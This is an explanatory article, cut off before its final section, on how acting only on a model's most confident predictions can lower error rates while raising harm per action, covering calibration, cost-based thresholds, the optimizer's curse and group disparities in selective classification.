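# When acting only on a model's most confident predictions concentrates harm

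## Confidence thresholds, calibration and the cost of a mistaken action

A confidence threshold is the minimum confidence score at which a system acts on a model's prediction. People usually read this score as the probability that the prediction is right. Below the threshold, the system abstains, either passing the case to a person or doing nothing. Banks, tax offices, hospitals and social media companies use such thresholds to reduce errors and the harm they cause. A stricter threshold usually lowers the share of actions that are wrong. Whether it also reduces harm depends on how much harm each wrong action does, and a model can be most confident in the cases where a wrong action does the most harm or a right one does little good.

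When a customer pays by card, the bank's fraud model scores the payment before the money moves. Suppose the bank blocks every payment that scores 0.95 or more. Most payments score far lower and go through, but occasionally a legitimate payment scores 0.97 and the bank blocks it. That block is a mistaken action, meaning an action based on a wrong prediction. A customer with a second card loses a few seconds, while a customer at a hotel desk abroad with no other card may lose the room.

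### Acting or abstaining

Researchers call this arrangement selective prediction and describe it with two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system does not abstain, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) defines selective risk this way for software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. If the bank scores 100,000 payments and blocks 100, 4 of them genuine, coverage is 0.1% and selective risk is 4%, counting each mistake as a loss of 1.

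The definition of selective risk allows any loss, so a wrong block could count as 1 for one customer and 50 for another. In practice, people often use the plain error rate. Jürgens and colleagues count each missed molecule as one, then use a procedure that picks a threshold to keep the selective risk under a chosen limit with high probability. A bank could use the same procedure to hold its share of wrong blocks below 5%, but it would still not know how much harm those blocks caused.

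Raising the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis. At the right-hand end, the system uses every prediction, so the risk is the model's overall average loss. As the threshold rises, coverage shrinks and the system moves left along the curve. Risk also falls if the confidence scores are good.

How far the error rate can fall depends on how the scores rank the cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real models with an ideal one that ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. With the ideal ranking, a model that is right 80% of the time would make no errors until coverage passed 80%, and at 90% coverage its accuracy would be 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. Real models fall short of this, partly because they give some wrong predictions higher confidence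 scores than some correct ones. The ideal ranking considers only whether each prediction is correct, so a model could match it at every level of coverage and still admit its most harmful errors first once coverage passes 80%.

The formal study of this "reject option" began with C. K. Chow, who in 1957 derived the best possible classifier for two settings, as Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi recount in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). In the first, each abstention carries a fixed penalty. In the second, abstaining carries no penalty, but the classifier may do it on only a limited share of cases. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave a general relation between the error rate and the abstention rate.

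If a mistake has a fixed cost of 1 and an abstention a fixed cost of d, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of 1 − p. Answering therefore has a lower expected cost than abstaining when p is above 1 − d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses d = 0.2 as an example. The classifier should then answer whenever p is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

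Chow's rule depends on all mistakes being equally harmful and on the probabilities being accurate. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Chow with the result that the largest of a classifier's probabilities is the best possible score for deciding when to abstain, provided those probabilities are accurate. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and abstentions when the probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

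### Calibration

Predictions are calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they come true. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an equivalent example for a classifier, in which seven of ten predictions made with confidence 0.7 should be right. If only four are right, the model is miscalibrated at that level. Full calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every level from 0 to 1.

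The usual way to check calibration is with a reliability diagram, which *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) traces to Murphy and Winkler in 1977. The diagram groups predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis against its share of correct predictions on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the model was overconfident, as when it gave predictions a confidence of 0.9 but only 75% of them were correct. A point above the diagonal means the model was right more often than its confidence implied.

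The expected calibration error, a common summary figure, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. It can be zero even for a useless model. Pavlovic describes a model that is shown ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7. The model is perfectly calibrated, but because every picture gets the same score, no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

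Calibration and ranking are different properties, and improving one may not change the other. The standard way to correct an overconfident model is to rescale its scores, for instance by turning every 0.95 into 0.85. Rabanser and Papernot point out that this rarely changes the order of the cases. If a bank blocks the top 0.1% of payments, it will block nearly the same ones before and after rescaling. If it blocks every payment that scores above 0.95, rescaling will change how many it blocks, but the same payments will still rank highest.

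Calibration also describes a model's average behavior, which can hide differences between cases. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) notes that a well-calibrated model may give identical probabilities to an easy case and a hard one. Averages can also hide miscalibration in whole groups of cases. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the reliability diagram for all the test items together lay close to the diagonal, but the model was overconfident by 0.22 on one group of items and underconfident by 0.05 on another. The overconfident group could also be the one where mistakes do serious harm.

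Confidence can also mean either the model's confidence in whichever answer it picks or the probability of one particular event, such as fraud. A model that puts the chance of fraud at 3% is 97% confident that the payment is genuine, but the bank acts only when the model predicts fraud.

A model can be calibrated overall, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and still give the wrong probabilities for a particular class. Suppose a model is 90% confident about each of 1,000 payments, and calls 500 of them fraud and 500 genuine. It is right about 410 of the fraud calls and 490 of the genuine ones, so its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence. But only 82% of the payments it calls fraud, the ones the bank might block, are fraudulent. Pavlovic describes a stricter standard, class-wise calibration, that would catch this error because it compares the probability given to each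 class with how often that class occurs. A bank deciding which payments to block needs to check the probability of fraud in this way.

Face-matching software and models that match pictures with captions produce similarity scores, which are not probabilities. Sarkar and colleagues tested a picture-caption model and found that the scores of correct matches varied much more for some classes than for others. A fixed cut-off on such a score therefore does not correspond to a fixed chance of being right.

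### When an action is worth taking

With a trustworthy probability in hand, the question of when to act has a simple answer. Let p be the probability that the action is right, b the benefit of a right action and c the cost of a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing. Acting then gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

p × b − (1 − p) × c.

This is above zero when p × (b + c) is greater than c, so the rule is to act when

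p > c/(b + c).

If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, the confidence threshold for acting is 0.5. If the harm is four times the good, the threshold is 0.8. A bank that blocks at 0.95 is acting as though a wrong block does 19 times as much harm as a right block does good, even if no one at the bank has calculated that ratio.

Medicine has had the same rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer introduced it, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the difference that treatment makes to a patient who has the disease and H is the harm it does to a patient who does not. Multiplying top and bottom by H gives H/(B + H), which is c/(b + c) with B for b and H for c. Doctors seem to follow a similar rule by instinct.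 *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes clinicians who treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

Malaria pills and chemotherapy clearly need different thresholds, but a single automated system often applies one threshold to everybody. According to the formula, that is right only if the ratio of b to c is the same in every case. For the two card customers, it isn't. If stopping a fraudulent payment is worth $100 in either case, and a wrong block costs $25 for the customer with a second card and $400 for the one at the hotel desk, the right thresholds are 25/125, or 0.2, and 400/500, or 0.8.

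A single threshold of 0.5 gives the wrong decision for both customers. At the hotel desk, blocking a payment with a 60% chance of fraud gains $60 on average but loses $160. For the customer with the second card, letting through a payment with a 40% chance of fraud passes up an average gain of $25 ($40 less $15). Raising the threshold to 0.8 would let through still more fraud on the second card, and it would protect the traveller only if the scores are accurate for travellers. If only 60% of the payments abroad that score 0.8 are fraudulent, each block at that score loses $100 on average. That overconfidence of 0.2 is close to the 0.22 that the pooled diagram hid in one group of items.

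Costs often vary from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) uses card payments as the standard example. The costs depend on the amount, so the best threshold changes with the size of the payment. The formula still works if each case has its own b and c, but a single threshold can't account for these differences. It does worst where the cost of a mistake rises with the score, because raising the threshold then keeps the cases where mistakes cost the most and drops those where they cost less.

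Three kinds of loss are easily confused here. The first is c, the harm a mistaken action does to someone the system should have left alone. The second comes from a correct action that helps nobody. For example, a bank may block a fraudulent payment that would have failed anyway because the customer had already cancelled the card. Then b is zero and the formula puts the threshold at c/c, or 1, so no uncertain prediction justifies the action. If the action also uses up an investigator's afternoon, b is negative, and even certainty would not justify it. The third is the loss from failing to act, such as the money stolen when a fraudulent payment goes through.

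The cost of failing to act is already included in b, which measures the difference between acting and not acting when the prediction is right. Adding it again would count it twice. Elkan found a similar error in a widely used set of German credit data. Its cost table charged a bank 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for turning away a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. With four applicants, one for each combination of decision and outcome, the bank earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a net loss of 4. Four good loans would earn it 4, a difference of 8, but the cost table gives a difference of 6. The table counts the profit on a good loan as a cost when the bank misses it, but leaves it out when the bank earns it.

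When selective risk is just an error rate, it includes only one of these three costs, and only as a count, regardless of size. The cancelled card counts as a success, and the fraud that went through is left out because the system abstained on that payment. An error rate of 4% among blocked payments could therefore come from a system that prevents a great deal of theft or from one that prevents almost none.

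### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even the error rate can be hard to measure, because the true outcome is known only for cases that somebody acted on or checked. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. Automated thresholds can create the same gap. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) covers loans, admissions and bail in a setting where the outcome appears only when the score passes the threshold. When a bank blocks payments that score above a fraud threshold, the missing outcomes are the ones above it, because a blocked payment never completes and the bank learns whether the block was a mistake only if it checks or the customer complains. Results from cases with known outcomes may not hold for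 the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer trained three models to detect blocked heart arteries from electrocardiograms, using patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. Among tested patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Untested patients had no test result, so the researchers used serious heart events and deaths within 30 days as an imperfect substitute, and the models scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance. The researchers' explanation is that doctors had tested some patients with normal-looking electrocardiograms because of symptoms or blood results that the models never received. A normal-looking electrocardiogram could therefore be associated with disease among tested patients, and a model that learned this pattern would rank untested patients the wrong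 way round.

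## How a higher threshold can lower the error rate and raise the harm per action

Suppose the bank could learn which blocks were mistaken and how much each mistake harmed the customer. It could then calculate its harm per action, which is the total harm from mistaken blocks divided by the number of all blocks. Harm per action can rise while the share of mistaken blocks falls, if a larger share of the remaining blocks affect customers like the traveller at the hotel desk.

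### The argument

Let W be 1 when an action is mistaken and 0 when it is right, and let c be what a mistake would cost in that case. Harm per action is the average of W × c over the cases where the system acts, and it has two parts:

E[Wc | act] = P(W | act) × E[c | act] + Cov(W, c | act).

P(W | act) is the error rate. E[c | act] is the average harm a mistake would cause, over all the cases where the system acts, including those it gets right. The covariance is positive if mistakes are more common where they would do more harm, negative if they are more common where they would do less, and zero if harm and mistakes are unrelated. The equation only rearranges the definition of covariance, so it holds for any model and any threshold.

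A stricter threshold does lower the error rate for most useful models. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) compared language models' accuracy on all questions with their accuracy on the ones where they were most confident. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% on all questions to 98.7% on its most confident 30%. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85.3% to 11.3% on its most confident 10%, so a strict threshold on confidence scores like those would raise the error rate.

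The next premise is that cases where a mistake would do more harm make up a growing share of the actions as the threshold rises, so E[c | act] rises too. This happens when the features that make the model confident also make a mistake more harmful. A large payment at a foreign hotel may score high because thieves often make such payments, but so do travellers with only one card, who are harmed more if the payment is wrongly blocked.

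The last premise is that, among cases that pass the same threshold, the model is wrong more often about costly ones than about ordinary ones. If the bank's training data contained few genuine payments by travellers, a 95% score may be right less often for payments abroad than for payments at home. The covariance is then positive. Harm per action rises whenever these two effects together outweigh the fall in the error rate.

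### A worked example

Suppose a mistake causes 1 unit of harm in an ordinary case and 20 units in a high-stakes one. The system acts on 1,000 cases with a low threshold and on 200 of those cases with a high threshold.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in ordinary cases | 900, with 180 mistakes | 120, with 3 mistakes |
| Actions in costly cases | 100, with 20 mistakes | 80, with 7 mistakes |
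| Error rate | 20% | 5% |
| Average cost if mistaken | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0.285 |
| Total harm | 580 | 143 |
| Harm per action | 0.58 | 0.715 |
| Costly cases' share of the harm | 69% | 98% |

At the low threshold, the model is wrong 20% of the time in both kinds of case, so the covariance is zero and harm per action is 0.2 × 2.9, or 0.58. At the high threshold, the error rate is 5%, a quarter of what it was, while the average harm an error would do has roughly tripled to 8.6. Those two changes alone would lower harm per action to 0.05 × 8.6, or 0.43, which is what it would be if the model were wrong 5% of the time in both kinds of case.

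The model is actually wrong in 2.5% of ordinary cases and 8.75% of costly ones. With only two kinds of case, the covariance is the product of their shares, the difference in their error rates and the difference in their costs, or 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.0625 × 19 = 0.285. Adding this to 0.43 gives 0.715, which is higher than the initial harm per action.

The same result follows from the 800 actions that the higher threshold removed. They included 190 mistakes, with a total harm of 437, or about 0.55 per action. That is slightly below the old average of 0.58, so removing them raised the average. Harm per action always rises when the removed actions did less harm, on average, than the full set.

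### What the stated confidence hides

Suppose the model gave all 200 remaining cases a confidence score of 95%. It was right in 190 of them, exactly 95%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But the overall average hides that it was right in only 73 of the 80 costly cases, or 91.25%.

Overstating confidence by less than four percentage points can reverse the decision to act. If a right action gains b = 1.5 and a wrong one does c = 20 in harm, the formula c/(b + c) puts the threshold for acting at 20/21.5, or about 93%. The stated confidence of 95% is above that threshold, but the true accuracy of 91.25% is below it. If the stated confidence were correct, each action in these cases would gain 0.95 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 20, or 0.425 on average. At the true accuracy, each one loses about 0.38 on average, for a total loss of 30.5 over the 80 cases.

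Calibration would have been enough if each kind of mistake always did the same harm. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, imagine someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. That person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%, and a calibrated forecast gives the right expected loss for that policy even if a better forecast exists. This works because the two losses are the same every day. If umbrellas were more awkward to carry on the days when the forecast overstated the chance of rain, the same calculation would underestimate the loss.

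*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposes a standard called decision calibration, under which a decision maker can use the predictions to compute the expected loss correctly before acting. The model in the worked example does not meet this standard. Someone who trusted the 95% figure would expect harm of 0.43 per action, but the actual harm would be 0.715. The difference of 0.285 is the covariance, and a calibration check that weights each case by the harm an error would cause would detect it.

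Calibration given the cost feature would remove that surprise, because predictions made with 95% confidence would then be right 95% of the time in both ordinary and costly cases. But harm per action could still rise. Suppose the high threshold left only 20 ordinary cases, with one mistake, and the 80 costly cases, with four. The model would be right 95% of the time in both kinds of case, but harm per action would be 81/100, or 0.81. With b = 1.5, each costly action would still be worth taking, so a rise in harm per action does not by itself mean that the system is making bad decisions.

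### Why total harm cannot rise unless something else changes

For a fixed model and a fixed set of cases, raising the threshold only removes actions, so the total harm from mistaken actions cannot increase. In the example, it falls from 580 to 143.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, contrast selective risk with "generalized risk", which divides the total loss by the number of cases the model receives instead of the number it accepts. If the model in the example scored 2,000 cases, with these costs as the loss, raising the threshold would lower its generalized risk from 0.29 to 0.0715 but raise its selective risk from 0.58 to 0.715. They recommend generalized risk for comparing systems across many thresholds, because averaging selective risk gives too much weight to mistakes made with high confidence. Switching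 to generalized risk changed the ranking of confidence scores on five of their six datasets.

In the example, harm per action falls within each kind of case, from 0.2 to 0.025 in ordinary cases and from 4 to 1.75 in costly ones. The overall figure rises only because costly cases go from 10% of actions to 40%. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. As long as the bank keeps everything else the same, nobody is worse off than before, and the rise in harm per action is an artefact of averaging.

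However, a lower error rate tends to change how people use a system. After seeing the error rate drop to 5%, the bank might extend the model to new markets until it again blocks 1,000 payments. With the same mix of cases and the same error rates, total harm would be 715, compared with the original 580. Harm would exceed 580 once the model blocked 812 payments.

The bank might also decide that a 95% accurate model no longer needs human checks. If reviewers had been catching 80% of the mistakes in each kind of case at the low threshold, the harm that got through was 116. Raising the threshold and dismissing the reviewers would increase it to 143.

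The limit covers only mistaken actions, but abstaining also loses the benefit of actions that would have been right. *UtilityBench* (2026) makes this criticism of generalized risk, which assigns no outcome value to rejected cases. If each right action is worth b = 1.5, the low threshold produces 800 right actions worth 1,200, for a net gain of 620 after the harm. The high threshold produces 190 right actions worth 285, for a net gain of 142. Acting on the 900 ordinary cases and none of the high-harm ones would have given the largest net gain, 900. An ordinary action has a positive expected gain whenever it is more than 40% likely to be right, and those actions were right 80% of the time.

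### When the costly cases are the easy ones

Mistakes can also fall mainly on low-cost cases, which makes the covariance negative. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, gave every case its own cost. For online comments, the cost depended on how much human annotators agreed about whether a comment was toxic, so misjudging a clear case had a higher cost than misjudging a disputed one. They then divided the total cost of a model's mistakes by the total cost of getting every case wrong. On a dataset of 1.8 million comments, a simple text model was wrong 5.3% of the time, but its mistakes accounted for only 1.8% of the possible cost. The gap was much smaller for photographs of wild and cultivated plants, where the error rate was 11.7% and mistakes accounted for 10.4% of the possible cost.

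Kang and Mussmann also had the models abstain on their least confident predictions. Cost-weighted error generally fell on all five datasets, so a stricter threshold helped by this measure.

The way Kang and Mussmann weight errors partly explains the result. Annotators tend to agree about clear cases, which are usually easier for a model as well. But how much a traveller needs a working card doesn't depend on how obvious a fraud is. Kang and Mussmann also warn that some cases may look ambiguous because they affect marginalized groups who are underrepresented among the annotators. Mistakes about those people would then get little weight.

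Their measure also removes the effect of a changing mix of cases, because it divides by the harm at stake in the cases that remain. In the worked example, it would fall from 20% (580/2,900) to 8.3% (143/1,720) even though harm per action rises. The falling curves therefore don't show whether harm per action rose or fell on those five datasets.

### The optimizer's curse

Selecting the highest scores can produce overconfidence even when no individual score is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value get less than the estimate on average. In one example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for each option averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten options, the highest averages 1.54.

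Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, that difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen option.

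The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, since the decision maker then usually picks it on its merits. If the three options are really worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler (2007), who corrected their earlier figure of 0.22. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, it is 0.07.

Thresholds select high estimates in a similar way, and the effect is strongest where the scores are noisiest. Suppose every suspicious payment has a true 80% chance of being fraud. At home, where the bank has plenty of data, half of these payments score 0.75 and half score 0.85. Abroad, where it has little data, half score 0.65 and half score 0.95. The scores average 0.80 in both places, but a threshold of 0.93 selects only the payments abroad whose scores are 0.15 too high. If wrong blocks also do more harm abroad, noise alone has concentrated the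 blocks there and made the model look more accurate than it is. With b = 1.5 and c = 20, each block loses 2.8 on average.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse makes estimates too optimistic but doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions. When someone must pick one of several options and all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate may still be the best choice. Inflated scores matter more with a threshold, because they can lead the bank to block a case it should leave alone.

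Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate sceptically and using Bayes' rule to combine it with what was known beforehand. A bank that knew how noisy its scores were, and that 80% of such payments abroad were fraudulent, would correct the 0.95 to 0.80 and not block the payment. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those prior probabilities. A bank could estimate them from past payments if it had checked enough of those payments.

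The corrected scores are calibrated, not unbiased in the sense of being right on average over repeated estimates of the same case. A calibrated score is right on average over all the cases that receive it, so selecting the high scores leaves them calibrated. Somani, Joshi and colleagues prove in *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) that a calibrated score stays calibrated after selection if the selection depends only on the score and chance. Calibration can fail if the selection also uses other information that helps predict the outcome, such as cost in the worked example. If a rule selects the costly cases from the 200 that scored 95%, the model is right on 91.25% of those it selects.

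Somani and colleagues measured this kind of failure in Microsoft's advertising system, where a model scores how relevant an ad is to a search and later filters remove many of the ads before an auction. The model's average calibration error was 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points when it scored the ads, but 7.8 to 8.1 points among the ads that survived the filters. Almost all of the shift came from the filters keeping ads that were less relevant than others with the same score. Refitting the scores on the surviving ads reduced the error by 60% in one region and 71% in another.

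Choosing a threshold can bring the curse back. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested confidence scores for models that answer questions about medical images. For each score, they picked the most permissive threshold that kept the error rate at or below 20% on one set of questions, then applied it to another set. The error rate on the second set exceeded 20% in 14 of 36 tests. Presumably some thresholds had met the limit on the first set by luck, and searching for the most permissive threshold favours those. When they required a statistical safety margin, the error rate exceeded the limit for only 1 of 20 thresholds.

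A model that is well calibrated on average over past data can still overestimate how well a system's choices will work when the system chooses among several actions for each person. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no policy could raise employment above what random placement achieved. A standard evaluation still reported gains of about 60%. Training a separate model for the evaluation does not reliably solve the problem, because both models can make the same systematic errors. Those errors may be small across the historical data but much larger for the placements the new policy prefers.

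## Five image and text datasets: abstaining helps some groups and not others

In the worked example, among predictions that passed the same threshold, the model was wrong more often about cases where mistakes do more harm than about ordinary ones. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, were the first to show systematically that real models can be this uneven. They trained standard models on five datasets, gradually raised the confidence threshold and tracked accuracy for each group of cases. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but on one, accuracy fell for the group where it was already lowest.

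### The datasets and groups

Each dataset contains a spurious correlation, in which some feature usually accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason for it. In two of them, researchers created or strengthened the correlation. Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds placed on photographs of land or water, with most waterbirds over water, so a model can do well by recognizing the background. In CheXpert-device, the task is to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, so a model can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. Jones and colleagues selected training images so that the presence of a support device, such as a drain, matched the diagnosis in 90% of them.

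The other three correlations were already in the data. Most blond people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, are women. CivilComments is a set of online comments, and those that mention a Christian identity tend not to be toxic. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often appear in the contradictory pairs.

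Jones and colleagues formed a group for each combination of right answer and misleading feature. They defined the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage. These groups are often small. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, and 1,387 of the 162,770 in CelebA show a blond man.

| Dataset | Task | Worst group | Its accuracy as coverage falls |
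|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Waterbirds on land | Rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion or not | Effusion without a support device | Rises and falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Toxic comments mentioning a Christian identity | Rises and falls |
| MultiNLI | Implied, contradictory or neutral | Neutral pairs with negation words | Rises slowly |

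On CelebA, the model was right about fewer than half of the blond men at full coverage, and its accuracy on them fell as the threshold rose. Its more confident predictions about blond men were therefore more likely to be wrong. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) report similar full-coverage accuracy for the worst group under ordinary training on this dataset, with 42% in their own tests and 47% in earlier published ones.

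On MultiNLI, abstaining on half the cases cut the worst group's error rate from 35% to 25%, but it cut the next-worst group's from 23% to 5%. On the other three datasets, the worst group never gained more than 10 points of accuracy until coverage was so low that the estimates became noisy, according to the researchers' post for the Stanford AI Lab.

The experiment measures unequal accuracy, not the harm mistakes cause. Misjudging a celebrity's hair color harms nobody, so the CelebA result doesn't measure harm per action. It does show that error rates can differ greatly between groups at the same threshold. If mistakes also do more harm in the less accurate group, the covariance between mistakes and the harm they cause is positive. The X-rays come closest to such a case, because patients with fluid but no drain may not have been treated yet. If a hospital sent home everyone whose X-ray the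 model confidently classified as clear, the patients sent home by mistake could be exactly these. Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which models were known to rely on misleading features, so their results don't show how common the problem is.

### The margin distribution

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, a number that combines the model's confidence with whether it was right. For a question with two possible answers, they convert the probability p that the model gives its chosen answer into ½ log(p/(1 − p)). The margin is this number if the answer is right and its negative if the answer is wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence therefore has a margin of 1.10 or −1.10, and one given with 50% confidence has a margin of 0.

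The margins of all the cases in a group form its margin distribution. At a threshold of τ, the system answers correctly when the margin is τ or more, answers wrongly when it is −τ or less, and abstains in between. If F(x) is the share of the group's cases with a margin of x or less, the group's accuracy is

(1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ)).

Raising τ removes both right and wrong answers. Accuracy rises if this removes a larger share of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones, and falls if it removes a larger share of the right ones.

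Suppose one group's margins are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a smaller group's have the same standard deviation but a mean of −0.25. At full coverage, the model's accuracy is about 84% in the first group and 40% in the second. At a threshold of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, its accuracy is 96% in the first group but only 32% in the second. At a threshold of 2, accuracy in the second group falls to 23%. If that group's mean were 0.25 instead, accuracy would rise from 60% at full coverage to 68% at a threshold of 1 and 77% at a threshold of 2.

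If the smaller group makes up 5% of all cases, overall accuracy rises from 82% to 94% at the threshold of 1. The number of mistakes in the smaller group drops by 62%, but its share of all mistakes doubles, from 17% to 34%.

Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this result for symmetric margin distributions that are "left-log-concave", meaning the logarithm of F is concave up to the mean. Normal distributions meet this condition. For these distributions, a group's accuracy rises with the threshold if the model is right about at least half of the group at full coverage, and falls otherwise. This fits CelebA but doesn't explain the mixed results on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The models were right about more than half of the worst group on both datasets, but the margins were not symmetric, with a longer tail on the side of confident mistakes.

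A model can also become more accurate on a group while that group falls further behind the others. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each model with an imaginary system that gives the same total number of right and wrong answers at every threshold but abstains without regard to group. In the example with normal distributions, the smaller group's accuracy at the threshold of 1 is 32%, but would rise to 68% under such a system. The real models were also substantially less accurate on the worst group than their imaginary counterparts.

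The researchers prove that matching the comparison gets harder as the initial gap grows. If a model is right for 70% of the worst group and 95% of everyone else, matching it requires borderline predictions to be at least six times as common in the worst group as elsewhere, relative to group size. The model would have to be less confident about the worst group, but the real models made many confident mistakes there.

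### Closing the gaps before abstaining

Since large gaps at full coverage tend to grow, Jones and colleagues tried to reduce them first. They used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to minimize the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. The resulting models' accuracy varied much less across groups, and raising the threshold then consistently improved the worst group's accuracy. It improved about as fast as in the imaginary system, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

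Accuracy still dropped in two MultiNLI groups when the model answered fewer than 1% of their cases. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 examples from those groups with the most confident predictions and found that 17 had the wrong label, so much of this drop probably came from labeling errors. The main drawback of group DRO is that someone has to decide which groups matter and label every training example by group.

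Choosing a separate threshold for each group may help more than retraining. Octadion and colleagues tested this with prediction sets, lists of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. When there are only two possible answers, listing both amounts to abstaining. In one test, lists made with a single threshold included the right answer for 89% of all images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land.

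Across five training methods, including a form of group DRO, the worst group's rate varied by up to 36 percentage points with a shared threshold but by at most 2.4 points with separate ones. Separate thresholds brought it to roughly 83% to 89% with every method. However, listing both answers always counts as a success on this measure, so a group can reach 90% by abstaining often. Better training still helped, since it tended to shorten the worst group's lists when the thresholds were separate.

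Guarantees for each group can greatly reduce coverage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested, on exam questions, thresholds that limit the risk within each level of difficulty. These thresholds reduced violations of the limit from 9–11% to zero, but the share of questions the models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with one overall limit.

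### Making confidence mean the same in every group

In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) proposed training models to meet a condition called sufficiency. A model meets it when, given the features it has extracted from a case, also knowing the person's group wouldn't help predict the right answer. The model's scores can then be calibrated within every group, so that 90% confidence means 90% accuracy for both men and women.

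Bu and colleagues prove that, with such scores, every group's accuracy rises with the threshold. A group's accuracy equals its average confidence, so removing the least confident cases raises both. The same holds for precision, the share of positive predictions that are right.

To push a model towards sufficiency, they trained a separate predictor for each group on the same extracted features, and penalized the features if the predictor for a case's own group did better than a randomly chosen group's predictor. They measured accuracy and the gap in precision between two groups, both averaged over all levels of coverage.

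| Dataset | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, sufficiency | Precision gap, standard training | Precision gap, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.931 | 0.887 | 0.220 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.852 | 0.975 | 0.094 | 0.013 |
| CivilComments | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.064 | 0.031 |

The gap shrank on all four datasets, but average accuracy on Adult fell by 4.4 points. The Adult test was artificially hard because the researchers had removed all but 50 of the high earners of one sex to create a bias. Like group DRO, the method needs group labels during training.

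Sufficiency also compares broader groups than the ones Jones and colleagues studied, such as men and women rather than blond men and everyone else. If 2% of men are blond, a model that predicts "not blond" with 98% confidence for every man is perfectly calibrated for men but wrong about every blond man.

### Predicting amounts instead of categories

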